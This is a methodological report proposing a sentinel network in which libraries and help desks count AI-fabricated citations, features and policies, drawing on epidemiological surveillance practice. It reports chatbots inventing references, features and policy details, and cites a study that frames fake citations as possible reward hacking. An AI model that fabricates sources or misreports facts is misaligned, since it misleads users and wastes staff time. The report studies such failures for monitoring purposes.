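Archives often have no single place where a particular letter or deed would have to be. Staff could confirm that a cited document doesn't exist if the archive has a complete inventory of the named series, or if the reference number is impossible under its numbering system. Without either, the case should stay at "probable", however sure the archivist feels. Archives would then have fewer confirmed cases than other libraries even if they received just as many fabrications, so the network should compare archives' counts mainly with their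 own past counts.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, needed questions that have no correct citation, and so had to check that candidate titles did not match real papers. A program first searched four databases for each title, allowing for small differences in spelling, and discarded the title if anything partly matched. A second program compared the title's meaning with the top search results and discarded close matches. In a trial, this second check caught all 30 pairs of known near-duplicates, but also treated 3 of 6 pairs of related but different papers as the same. That kind of error is safer when the goal is to prove that a paper doesn't exist. Naboulsi also sorted the citations that the models produced, and put about 35 percent in a third category, unverifiable. A sentinel form needs this category too, so that staff don't have to guess about citations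 they can't verify.

Finding a title in an index doesn't prove that the work exists, either. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a conference paper that does not exist, and other papers had cited it. Ojala reports that medical librarians search Google Scholar for the exact title, but warns that this can fail if the false citation came from there.

Even curated databases can include fake items. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two large American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, both added the full text of an invented court case in June 2023, after a judge attached it to an opinion sanctioning the lawyers who had cited it. The databases removed the text within days, but a librarian who searched before then could have concluded that the case was real. Staff should accept the item itself, or the publisher's own page for it, as proof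 that it exists, and treat a bare index entry as a lead.

### Errors that people make

People garbled citations long before chatbots. Ojala gives the example of "O. Uplavici", the Czech title of an 1887 paper on dysentery. The title was mistaken for the author's name until 1938. A reader who asks for a work by Uplavici wants a real paper, so once staff identify it, the contact does not count as a case.

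Researchers use different criteria to distinguish a garbled citation from a fabricated one. Suppose a citation gives a real paper's title and authors but the wrong journal and page numbers. Sakai and colleagues count a reference as fabricated if at least two key details match no reliable source, so they would apparently include this one. Naboulsi treats wrong details as an ordinary error if they still point to the same work, and as a fabrication if they identify a different one. An audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet*, described in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, classified a reference as fabricated only if it appeared in none of four databases.

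Naboulsi's rule suits a library best because the staff already work out what the reader wants. If they can identify the work, they should log a citation error. These errors should be counted separately, because there are signs that models now invent fewer works and misdescribe more real ones.

According to the UNC Law Library, Lexis plans to distinguish four kinds of fabrication when it marks court opinions that discuss them: a fictional citation, a fictional case name attached to the citation of an unrelated real case, a fictional quotation from a real case, and a fictional holding (the legal point a court decided) attributed to a real case. A library would notice the first kind, and probably the second, because the name would not match the case at that citation. The other two involve real cases, which a library would supply as requested, so the case definition above leaves them out.

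### Where the reference came from

Some references to nonexistent works have nothing to do with AI. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2017) traces a nonexistent article, "The art of writing a scientific article", which is listed in an Elsevier journal's guidelines for authors. Nearly 400 works had cited it by 2017. A request for it today could easily meet the criteria for a probable case. A confirmed case therefore also requires an AI source, and "probable" should mean only that the item is probably fabricated.

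Asking users where they found a reference helps, but it can also change the number of confirmed cases when the number of failures hasn't changed. The Library of Virginia told Vergano that it would ask researchers to disclose whether a source came from AI. If a site starts asking this in March, its confirmed cases will jump that month. Confirmed cases can also fall when people learn that an honest answer is unwelcome, as curl's maintainers discovered. The total of probable and confirmed cases should give a steadier trend, since moving a case from one level to the other doesn't change it.

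Many readers, like Kristan's patrons with their newspaper reading list, can't name an AI source because they never used one. Downes (2026) warns in the library guide *AI hallucinations* that fabricated citations can also spread when academics pad their reference lists with works they haven't used. A strict reading of the definition would leave all these contacts at "probable". It seems reasonable to confirm a second-hand case, and mark it as second-hand, if the writer of the list or paper has admitted using AI, as the newspaper list's writer did.

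The form should record the title of the requested book as well as the contact, because thirty requests for one book from a newspaper list are evidence of a single AI error that many people read, while requests for thirty different books suggest many separate errors.

The model and its version will usually be unknown. A patron may remember only that "the AI" suggested a book, and someone who read a summary at the top of a search page may not know that a model wrote it. Staff should write down the name the user gives and the approximate date of the answer, and enter "unknown" for whichever is missing. If most models are recorded as "unknown", the counts can't be used to compare companies.

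### Adapting the definition to a help desk

A software company can establish that something doesn't exist more easily than a library can, because someone at the company knows what the product does. But products change. If a chatbot describes a menu that the company removed two years ago, the answer is out of date rather than invented, and staff should log it separately. A feature may also exist only on a paid plan, in one country or in a trial with a few users, and a front-line worker may not know this. The specialist's check at the second level is meant to catch such cases.

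Staff must judge each contact by what was true on the day it came in. Soundslice later built the tablature feature that ChatGPT had described, but the earlier uploads still count as cases because the feature did not exist when users sent them.

Staff should check the details of any policy a model describes. Air Canada did offer reduced fares to bereaved travellers, so checking only that the policy existed would have missed the chatbot's error, which was to say that customers could claim the fare after travelling.

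Instructions need a further test, since the result may be wrong even if every step exists. A chatbot might direct someone to a real reset button that erases the files they wanted to recover. Staff would have to compare the whole sequence of steps with the official instructions. An office IT desk that supports other companies' software can't ask the team responsible for it and would have to rely on published manuals, so more of its cases would stay at "probable".

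### Codes that hide cases

Interlibrary loan systems already record why a request failed, but their codes date from a time when staff could assume that the item existed. The National Library of Medicine's *DOCLINE Help* lists the codes for DOCLINE, the system medical libraries use to borrow from each other, and none of them means that an item does not exist. The closest is "Incomplete", for a citation that the lender believes is incomplete or incorrect. A request for an invented article therefore gets the same code as a request with one wrong digit in the volume number.

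If the journal is invented, the lender may choose "Not owned" instead of "Incomplete". DOCLINE then passes the request to the next library, whereas "Incomplete" would end it. One fabricated journal could therefore produce a series of "Not owned" entries that look like ordinary gaps in collections.

The loan system of OCLC, the organisation that runs WorldCat, has a code called "Not found as cited". OCLC's *Use the Reasons for No Reports to optimize borrowing and lending* explains the code as a possible citation error and suggests that lenders send a conditional reply instead, so that the borrowing library can correct the citation. This makes sense when the citation for a real item contains a typo, but it also means that the code may never appear in the record when the item is invented.

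These codes are still an easy place to start. A library that uses OCLC's system can export each month's refusals, pick out those marked "Not found as cited" and check them again. For new requests, the simplest change would be to keep the old codes, so that the existing series continues, and add one field for whether the item exists, with the answers "yes", "no" and "unresolved".

The wording of a label should stay fixed once people start using it to count cases. The UNC librarian who wrote about the invented case had set up an alert for opinions carrying Westlaw's warning about AI-generated citations. The alert stopped working when Westlaw reworded the warning in spring 2026. Anyone using it to count cases could have thought the problem had disappeared.

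### How often a flag is right

Any check will miss some cases and flag some requests that are not cases. Suppose staff check 1,000 requests, of which 20 are true cases. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that they flag. If it is 80 percent, they flag 16 and miss 4. Specificity is the share of non-cases that they leave unflagged. If it is 95 percent, they wrongly flag 49 of the other 980 requests.

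| | True cases | Non-cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged requests that are true cases, here 16 of 65, or about 25 percent. Three out of four flags are wrong, even though the check is right about 95 percent of non-cases, because there are 49 times as many non-cases as cases. The general formula, with prevalence as the share of requests that are true cases, is:

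predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If 150 of 1,000 requests are true cases, the same check flags 120 of them and about 42 of the other 850. The predictive value rises to about 74 percent, although the staff are no better at identifying cases. A site with few fabrications will therefore have a larger share of false alarms among its flagged requests than a site with many, even if both check equally well.

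Errors of this kind also distort trends. Between the two examples, true cases rose 7.5-fold, from 20 to 150, but flags rose only 2.5-fold, from 65 to about 162. False alarms alone can also increase flags. If new staff lower specificity from 95 to 90 percent while true cases stay at 20, flags increase from 65 to 114. Epidemiologists can correct an estimate of prevalence for such errors, but only if they know the sensitivity and specificity.

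A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If staff search the wider indexes for the 65 flagged requests, and this step keeps 95 percent of the true cases and rules out 90 percent of the false alarms, about 15 true cases and 5 false ones remain. The predictive value rises from 25 to about 76 percent, while overall sensitivity falls slightly, from 80 to 76 percent. The calculation assumes that an item missing from the catalogue is no more likely than others to be missing from the wider indexes. Zines and local pamphlets are often missing from both, so for them the second search will rule out fewer false alarms than in this example.

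Sensitivity is harder to measure than predictive value. An expert can find the predictive value by reviewing the 65 flags, but the 4 missed cases are among the 935 requests that nobody flagged, and a random sample of 100 of those would probably contain none of them. A better method would be to slip known fabrications into the requests and count how many the staff flag.

### What citation-checking tools can do

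Software could do the second check, since it can search several databases in seconds. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references, 33 faulty and 71 genuine. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 faulty references but wrongly flagged 36 genuine ones. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged only 20 but missed 15 faulty ones. Errors often came from badly extracted PDF text and gaps in the databases.

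In a larger test, Kim and colleagues found that the tools wrongly flagged between 4 and 70 percent of genuine references. The last column below applies the formula above to the published error rates, assuming that 2 percent of references are faulty.

| Tool | Tested by | Faulty references caught | Genuine references flagged | Predictive value at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | Kim and colleagues | 22% | 4% | 9% |
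| Claude Opus 4.7 without search | Kim and colleagues | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | Kim and colleagues | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kim and colleagues | 99% | 4% | 35% |
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 97% | 51% | 4% |

Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside their benchmark, so they treat its result as an upper limit. Models released since then may do better. But even the best combination in the table would be wrong about two flags in three at this prevalence, so a librarian would still have to review the flags.

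Access to databases raised GPT-5.1's detection rate, but the model also flagged more genuine references, because it tended to flag an item as soon as one search found nothing. Hurried staff could easily make the same mistake. Many of the models also wrongly flagged papers published after their training data ended, so a library should be especially careful with flags on new publications.

Published scores for such tools need a close look. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool tested only on confirmed fabrications, and acknowledges that a program that flagged every citation would have scored perfectly. Such a test measures sensitivity but not specificity. Rankings can also depend on how a faulty citation is defined. When Kim and colleagues changed how they scored inaccurate citations of real works, a different tool came first.

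A sentinel network could use a tool to sort published references for human review, but not archival records, because the databases behind these tools rarely cover them. A tool that searches the live web also needs regular testing. Naboulsi's automatic checker became worse at finding real works during the study, which made it more likely to label references "fabricated". In a weekly count, a fault like that would look like a rise in fabricated references.

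### Keyword search followed by human reading

Danish psychiatrists have used a two-stage method to look for a much more serious failure, chatbots making patients' mental illness worse. *New research*, Aarhus University's press release on the study, reports that they screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". In 38 patients, chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often involving delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

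According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, the records contained more than ten million notes from September 2022 to June 2025, and the search terms included twenty common misspellings. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two people read those notes. If their judgements were right, 38 of the 126 patients were cases, which gives the keywords a predictive value of about 30 percent. A mention of a chatbot is a weak sign of harm, and the release points out that some patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, such as to understand their symptoms.

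The share of cases the search found is unknown, because nobody read the millions of notes without a keyword. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, says the 38 patients are only a small part of the total. He also attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. The researchers do not claim to have shown that chatbots caused the harm.

Help desks could search their old tickets in the same way, with two people reading every ticket that mentions a chatbot. This would be an easy way to find out whether such cases occur at all, but it would miss cases where the ticket doesn't mention the chatbot.

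## Choosing sites and correcting for who uses them

Two sites can record very different numbers of cases even when they use the same case definition. A university library mostly serves students, while many of a suburban public library's readers are retired and may never have used a chatbot. A network therefore has to choose its sites deliberately and correct its figures for who uses each site.

Health agencies mainly consider four things when they pick a site. They need to know the size of its catchment, the people who would go there if they fell ill, to turn case counts into a rate. The site must also see enough patients to produce a usable number of cases, cover a region that other sites don't, and be willing to take part.

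### How Indonesia got from 2,165 hospitals to six

The World Health Organization's 2012 guideline on influenza surveillance advises countries to look for stability, feasibility and representativeness when choosing sentinel sites. It sets no ideal number of sites, but recommends starting with one or a few and adding more only if those work well.

*Application of WHO’s guideline for the selection of sentinel sites* (Susilarini, Sitorus and colleagues, 2014) describes how Indonesia used the guideline to choose hospitals for monitoring severe respiratory infections. Of the country's 2,165 hospitals, officials considered only the 50 public ones that had taken part in earlier schemes, and removed those with a poor record of sending complete reports on time. They picked eight of the remaining 20, in different parts of the archipelago, and visited each with a checklist of 21 questions.

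All eight hospitals had the necessary staff and refrigerators, as well as the patient addresses needed to estimate a catchment. But managers at two, both in Kalimantan, did not want to take part because the work would have been hard to coordinate internally. The team dropped both, reasoning that a willing hospital can solve most other problems. Managers might also agree just to please their visitors, so the chosen hospitals had to confirm their commitment in a formal letter listing the responsible staff.

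That left six hospitals, which was also the number the budget could support for three years at about $40,000 per site per year. Less than a quarter of that money paid for collecting and testing specimens. Most of the rest went on training, monitoring visits and meetings, which a library network would also need.

Susilarini and colleagues explain that they did not put a site in every province because neighbouring provinces with similar populations would have supplied more cases but little new information. For the same reason, a fifth university library would probably add less to a network than a first workplace help desk.

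### Random samples and volunteers

Indonesia chose its hospitals by judgement. The United States selects hospitals at random for its National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which CPSC, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, uses to estimate how many people go to emergency departments with injuries from products such as toys and tools. CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information* explains the design. The agency took a list of 4,723 hospitals, divided them into five groups, or strata, and selected 100. Each hospital's basic weight is the number of hospitals in its stratum divided by the number selected:

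| Stratum | Hospitals | Selected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small emergency department | 2,984 | 43 | 69.4 |
| Medium | 860 | 26 | 33.1 |
| Large | 528 | 12 | 44.0 |
| Very large | 286 | 11 | 26.0 |
| Children's hospital | 65 | 8 | 8.1 |

Ten injuries at small hospitals in the sample represent about 694 nationwide, compared with only about 81 for ten at children's hospitals, so CPSC warns visitors to its website not to compare raw counts.

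The agency adjusts the weights every month for hospitals that don't report. If 3 of the 43 small hospitals send nothing, each of the other 40 counts for 7.5 percent more (43 ÷ 40 = 1.075). When a hospital leaves for good, staff invite the nearest hospital in the same stratum, then the next nearest, until one agrees.

A random sample still depends on hospitals' willingness to take part. CPSC (2026) reported in July 2026 that the system had roughly 70 hospitals, with none in 14 states. The monthly adjustment assumes that hospitals that don't report see the same injuries as the others in their stratum, which becomes less plausible as more hospitals drop out. According to the American Hospital Association's *Consumer Product Safety Commission Agenda and Priorities FY 2027 and/or 2028* (2026), staff have had to read and code the records by hand, which has discouraged hospitals from joining. The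 agency plans to switch to electronic records by early 2027. The association supports the change in principle but wants participation to stay voluntary.

From 2000, NEISS also recorded falls, car crashes and other injuries unrelated to products, under an agreement with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Carrier Management (2025) reported that job cuts at the CDC were ending this work, and that a source expected NEISS to collect 20 to 65 percent less data. A library network that relied on one sponsor could lose its data series in the same way.

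Many networks can't draw a random sample. The French *Sentinelles* network is made up of volunteers, who are about 1 percent of the country's family doctors. Only a few percent of doctors agree to join such networks, and most leave after a couple of years. Souty and Boëlle (2016), in *Improving incidence estimation in practice-based sentinel surveillance networks*, found that Sentinelles doctors reported 3.6 percent fewer flu-like cases for every 10 additional doctors per 100,000 inhabitants in their district. In a typical epidemic, a doctor in a district with 75 doctors per 100,000 people reported 42 cases, while one in a district with 125 reported 34. Where doctors are scarce, each serves more people and spends more of the day on acute illness.

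Souty and Boëlle tested how much the choice of doctors matters by simulating flu epidemics and estimating their size from different panels. Randomly chosen panels came within 4 percent of the truth on average. A seemingly balanced panel, with one doctor in each of 96 administrative centres, underestimated the epidemic by 24 percent. Another panel, designed to cover as many people as possible, overestimated it by a third. Weighting for the local density of doctors reduced the error for every panel but did not eliminate it.

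Libraries probably have a similar problem. If a town has six libraries that answer questions, residents' requests for nonexistent books will be spread over six desks, and each desk will record fewer than it would if it were the only one in town. The network should therefore record how many other desks serve the same readers.

Volunteers can be typical in some respects. The French volunteers worked in districts averaging 94 doctors per 100,000 people, close to the national figure of 96. A library network could do a similar check by comparing the sites that join with those that decline.

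### Who uses AI models and who uses libraries

England has recent figures on both groups. According to the government's *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* (2026), 31 percent of people aged 16 and over had used a public library in person in the past year. DSIT (2026), the UK's science and technology department, found that 59 percent of adults in the UK had used generative AI in the past three months. The two groups differ sharply by age:

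| Age | Used a public library in person (England) | Used generative AI (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 27% | 75% or more |
| 25–29 | 26% | 75% or more |
| 35–44 | 39% | 75% or more |
| 75–79 | 33% | 18% (ages 75–84) |
| 85 and over | 23% | 8% |

People in their late seventies are more likely to visit a library than people in their late twenties, but far less likely to use generative AI. A sample of public library visitors would therefore include too few of the young adults who use these models most.

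Education and occupation may need less correction than age. Three-quarters of people with a degree had used generative AI, compared with 19 percent of those with no qualifications. Similarly, 35 percent of people in higher managerial and professional jobs had visited a library, compared with 23 percent of those in routine and manual jobs. Library users may thus resemble AI users in social class even though they differ in age.

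The library figures leave out visits for work, school or college, so they miss much of students' library use. They also vary widely by place, from 14 percent in the City of London to 48 percent in Richmond upon Thames. When Bromley Council, in outer London, surveyed its library users in 2023, 34 percent of the 746 who answered were 65 or over and 3 percent were under 25. Older readers may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire, but a network can't assume every library has the national mix of users.

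Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 49 percent of U.S. adults used chatbots, including 66 percent of those under 30 and 23 percent of those 65 and over. An older Pew survey found that Americans aged 18 to 29 were more likely than older Americans to have used a library in the past year. In England, people in their twenties are less likely than average to do so. The surveys' different questions may explain some of this difference, but correcting an American site with English figures would be risky.

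The weights also depend on who counts as an AI user. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 38 percent told the Pew Research Center that they read the AI summaries above search results, while 23 percent said they use chatbots. A network that based its weights on chatbot users alone would underrepresent older people who find a false claim in a search summary.

### Who asks, and which staff notice

AI users also differ in how carefully they check what they read. In a survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), about 90 percent of users said that checking a chatbot's answers was fully or mostly their own responsibility, but only 30 percent checked regularly, and 35 percent rarely or never did. *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, a company press release in the National Law Review, gives a much lower figure for people who rarely or never check, about 12 percent. The two surveys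 may have reached different people or worded their questions differently, so neither figure should serve as a weight.

Careful users may be missing from a library's records because they discard invented references themselves. Users who trust the chatbot's summary completely may also be missing, because they may see no reason to read the source. According to the press release, 14 percent of daily users always verify AI answers, compared with 17 percent of all users. If that difference is real, daily users, who meet the most false answers, are slightly less likely to discover them.

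Calls to NHS Direct, England's former telephone health line, show how much the habit of asking for help can vary. In *Tracking the spatial diffusion of influenza and norovirus using telehealth data*, Cooper, Smith and colleagues (2008) found that yearly calls ranged from 33 to 212 per 1,000 people between areas. Rates of illness are very unlikely to have differed sixfold, and Cooper and colleagues point instead to local arrangements for seeing a doctor out of hours, social deprivation, and how long the local service had existed. Older people used the line least, although they see doctors often.

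A library that advertises a chat service on every page of its website will get more questions than one that answers only by telephone. Cooper and colleagues dealt with differences in use between areas by comparing each area's calls with its own earlier level. This can detect a rise as long as local habits stay the same, but it can't show which area has more illness.

Differences between staff need a separate correction. Suppose a medical library and a public library each receive 20 requests for fabricated references in a month. If the medical librarians recognise 80 percent and the public librarians 40 percent, they will log 16 and 8 cases. This gap comes from the staff, so adjusting for users' age or education will not close it. The network would have to measure each desk's sensitivity, for example with planted fabrications, and divide the desk's logged cases by it (16 ÷ 0.8 = 8 ÷ 0.4 =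 20). This simplified example ignores false alarms.

### Correcting the mix of users

If a network knows which groups its contacts come from, it can reweight them to match the population of AI users. Statisticians call this post-stratification, because they sort people into groups after collecting the data:

weighted case share = sum over all groups of (group's share of AI users × case share in that group)

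Suppose a site records 1,000 contacts, mostly from students:

| | Contacts | Cases | Case share | Share of AI users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 800 | 40 | 5% | 30% |
| Other adults | 200 | 2 | 1% | 70% |
| Total | 1,000 | 42 | 4.2% | 100% |

The crude case share is 4.2 percent. Students make up 80 percent of the contacts but only 30 percent of AI users, so the weighted share is:

0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 1% = 2.2%

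The corrected figure is the case share the site would have recorded if students and other adults had made up the same proportions of its contacts as they do of AI users. It does not measure the share of AI answers that are false or the share of AI users who have been misled.

The 30 percent figure is made up but plausible. DSIT found that 27 percent of generative AI users in its online sample used it for education or study, though they may not all be students.

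The weighted figure depends heavily on the smaller group, the other adults, because each of their contacts has a weight of 3.5 (0.70 ÷ 0.20), compared with 0.375 for each student contact (0.30 ÷ 0.80). Two more cases among the other adults would raise the figure from 2.2 to 2.9 percent, while two more among the students would raise it only to about 2.3 percent.

Pollsters face the same problem. The Pew Research Center (2026) weights its panel to match known totals for age, education, sex, race and other traits, because only about 3 percent of the people it tries to recruit answer a given survey. It also trims the most extreme weights so a few people can't sway the result too much. A sentinel network could do the same, or combine several weeks of contacts from a small group before weighting them.

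These corrections work only if the site records which group each person belongs to. Influenzanet, a European project in which volunteers report their own flu symptoms online, asks them about age, sex, occupation and home area when they sign up. Cantarelli, Debin and colleagues used these answers to compare 25,481 participants with official statistics in *The representativeness of a European multi-center network for influenza-like-illness participatory surveillance* (2014), and found that the youngest and oldest people were under-represented. Participation ranged from 2 per 100,000 people in Italy to 76 in the Netherlands.

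A reader who only wants a book won't answer many questions. It may be enough to ask for an age band and whether the request is for study, work or private use, if a survey of AI users has the same categories. Extra questions would help only if the answers are related to the case share. As Souty and Boëlle note, weighting by an irrelevant trait makes an estimate less precise without making it less biased.

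Weights also go out of date. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans using ChatGPT rose from 33 to 61 percent among those under 30, and from 4 to 19 percent among those 65 and over, according to the Pew Research Center. Weights from 2023 would now give older people far too little influence.

Updating the weights can itself change the trend, though. If students fell from 30 to 20 percent of AI users in the example, the weighted case share would drop from 2.2 to 1.8 percent even if the case share within each group stayed the same. A network should therefore publish one series with current weights and another with fixed weights. If only the series with current weights falls, the mix of users has changed, and the fall is not evidence that the models have improved.

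### Where the correction fails

Post-stratification assumes that, within each group, the people who contact a site resemble those who don't. For example, students who come to a library desk have to be typical of students who use AI, at least in how often their questions are based on a false answer from an AI model.

That assumption fails if the decision to ask depends on the failure itself. Suppose students at one university want to read 1,000 articles that chatbots have recommended, and 20 of them (2 percent) don't exist. The students find most of the real articles online and ask the library for only a tenth of them, or 98. They can't find the fabricated ones, so they ask the library for half of them, or 10. Fabricated articles then make up 10 of the library's 108 requests, or 9.3 percent, more than four times the true share. Weighting can't correct this, because the requests for real and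 fabricated articles come from the same group of students and get the same weight.

A library can also see too few cases, if most students are satisfied with the chatbot's summary of an invented article and never look for the article itself. A desk cannot tell from its own records whether its count is too high or too low.

Weighting cannot correct for a group that never contacts the library, because nobody knows what share of its questions would be cases if it did. In the example above, suppose that AI users are 30 percent students, 50 percent other adults like those at the desk, and 20 percent people who never contact a library. The first two groups contribute 2 percentage points to the weighted share (0.30 × 5% + 0.50 × 1%). The share of cases among the third group's questions could in principle be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the weighted share for all AI users could be anything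 from 2 to 22 percent.

An analyst could drop the missing group and rescale the rest, which gives 2.5 percent (2 ÷ 0.8), but this assumes that the missing people are like the others. In England the missing group could be large, since 64 percent of people had no contact with public libraries in the past year, in person or online, not counting contact for work or study. The network would need other kinds of sites to reach them.

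### A possible mix of sites

Nobody has tested which combination of sites would work best, so the mix below is a proposal based on cases that libraries and help desks have described and on the surveys above.

| Site | What it would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Academic library | Many requests for full texts, from students and researchers | Few older adults or people without higher education |
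| Public library | All ages, including people with no university or employer to ask | General staff, who may miss a convincing fabrication |
| Medical library | Staff who check citations closely, and requests where an error could affect patients | A small and unusual group of users |
| Law library | Invented court cases, which staff can check at the exact place cited | Lawyers may check citations themselves first |
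| Workplace IT desk | Employees who never use a library, and a known headcount | Tickets may not mention that a chatbot was involved |
| Software company's help desk | Invented features, judged by people who know the product | Users of one product only |
| Public-service desk | Invented rules and deadlines | Strict confidentiality, and no evidence yet that staff see such cases |

The surveys give some reason to use sites other than libraries. The Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of employed Americans use chatbots for tasks at work, so a workplace help desk could reach many people whom a library would miss. In the UK, 16 percent of generative AI users in DSIT's online sample had used it for legal or financial issues, which people might later take to a public advice desk.

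Following the WHO's advice, the network could begin with two academic and two public libraries, because fabricated references are the best-documented failure, and add other types of site once those libraries report reliably. It should have at least two sites of each type. If cases double at only one academic library, the cause may be a new member of staff or a single course assignment, but a doubling at both makes a change in the models or in how students use them more likely.

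Each site also needs enough contacts. CPSC considers an injury estimate unreliable if it rests on fewer than 20 cases or fails to meet other criteria. If 1.5 percent of questions were cases, a library that gets 400 questions a week would reach 20 cases in a little over three weeks, and one that gets 50 would take about half a year. Small libraries could still take part by sharing a reporting desk, as some already share a chat service.

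The catchment is clear for a university, which knows how many students it has, and for an employer's IT desk. It is much less clear for the Library of Virginia or the Red Cross archive, because anyone in the world can email them. Such places may get unusually many questions about fabricated records and would be worth including, but they could report only the share of questions that involve such records, not a rate per 1,000 people.

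A site's location probably matters less for detecting AI failures than for detecting influenza, because influenza spreads from place to place, while a popular chatbot is available in Leeds and Bristol on the same day. Language and subject may matter more, since a model could invent more references in Welsh than in English, or in local history than in medicine. A network with money for one more site might therefore do better to add a new language than a new city.

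Within each type of site, the network could draw sites at random where a list exists, as NEISS does. For American public libraries, the national survey by the Institute of Museum and Library Services (2025) could supply the list. Software help desks probably have no such list, so organisers would have to choose them by judgement, as Indonesia did with its hospitals. They should record every site that declines, with its size and type of users. If most refusals come from small, overworked libraries, the network will know that its figures leave out that kind of site.

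## Getting staff to report while protecting users

A site that has joined the network may still report very little, since each report takes time and rarely benefits the person who makes it. Medicine has the best measurements of under-reporting. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug side effects. In the median study, 94 percent of those side effects had never reached the official reporting scheme.

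Doctors did not reliably report the worst cases either. Some studies in general practice found less under-reporting of serious reactions, with a median of 80 percent compared with 95 percent for all reactions. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was still 95 percent.

In the middle half of the studies, 82 to 98 percent of side effects went unreported. Reporting schemes in that range receive between 2 and 18 reports for every 100 side effects, so no standard multiplier can correct their counts. A sentinel network could still follow trends with a reporting probability as low as 6 percent, provided that probability stayed steady.

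### Two systems that get people to report

American hospitals must by law report medical devices that cause deaths or serious injuries. Even so, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes under-reporting as "a huge problem" before 2002, when it launched MedSun, the Medical Product Safety Network, to overcome it in at least some hospitals. According to the FDA's *Adverse Event Program for Medical Devices* (2020), the network had about 300 sites. They received no payment, only reminders such as posters and badge cards, which cost about $32 per hospital a year. About 90 percent of the reports covered close calls and potential harm, which the law did not require hospitals to report.

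Each site has a few trained reporters, typically including a risk manager and an engineer, to whom colleagues bring problems. Engleman, Rich and colleagues, in *Medical Product Safety Network (MedSun) Collaborates with Medical Product Users*, call the relationship with this small, motivated group the key element of the network. Most of the paper's writers worked for the FDA, so they are not neutral, but their explanation is plausible because people can easily leave a duty shared by a whole hospital to someone else.

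Staff in a pilot at hospital laboratories also wanted prompt feedback, reminders, and a form that takes less than 15 minutes. Many laboratories were used to reporting problems only to the manufacturer, and staff were unsure which problems merited a report. In July 2006 the FDA launched a subnetwork for laboratories, with training on these points. The FDA received 8 reports on laboratory products in the six months before the launch and 16 in the six months after. Even if nothing had changed, chance would split 24 reports at least this unevenly about 15 percent of the time. If the increase was real, the launch and training are a more likely cause than a sudden decline in product quality. A library network could see a similar rise in its first months, so those months would be a poor baseline.

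The US aviation system had to overcome a stronger reason for silence, the fear of punishment. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood a clearance to approach Dulles airport, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped, but only United's pilots heard about it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted a national system for sharing such near misses, but realised that pilots would not trust one run by the agency that could suspend their licences. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the FAA therefore asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to run the system. It opened in 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

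A pilot who files a report puts their name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA can use the strip to contact the pilot with questions, then stamps it with the time and returns it as a receipt, keeping no copy. Analysts also delete identifying details from the report. If the FAA learns of the same violation from another source, it can still find the pilot at fault. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or signs of incompetence.

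Confidentiality removes a risk of reporting, and the waiver leaves a pilot who has made an honest mistake better off for having reported it. Pilots and others usually submit more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. The waiver may skew them towards incidents in which somebody fears a penalty.

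Librarians don't need such a waiver, because the invented citation is not their mistake. Users are the ones at risk of discipline, such as a student whose university bans chatbots for an assignment or an employee who pasted company data into an unapproved tool. If an IT desk passes such details to managers, employees will soon stop mentioning chatbots. Each site should therefore promise in writing not to use sentinel records for discipline.

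### Costs and motives at the desk

MedSun reporters told the FDA that the online form typically took them 30 minutes. That is tolerable for a hospital, since the FDA expected only about 18 reports a year from each one. A library with 6 cases a week would file 312 reports a year, which would take 156 hours, or about four working weeks. A two-minute form would reduce that to just over 10 hours.

Searching for the item takes longer than filling in the form. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that the library would probably have to limit the time it spends verifying information. A limit is sensible for the library, but it would lower the number of recorded failures even if the actual number stayed the same. Suppose a library receives 20 requests for fabricated items a month, and staff with unlimited time can confirm that 16 of the items don't exist. With a 20-minute limit per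 request, they might confirm only 10, so recorded cases would fall by more than a third.

The network can partly correct for this if staff mark the rest "unresolved, time limit reached" and then finish the search for a random few. Suppose 30 requests are unresolved, some for fabricated items and some for real but obscure ones. If staff search fully for 10 of them and find that 2 are fabricated, about 6 of the 30 are probably fabricated, which brings the total back to 16. An estimate from 10 requests will often be far off, so the network should combine several months of samples.

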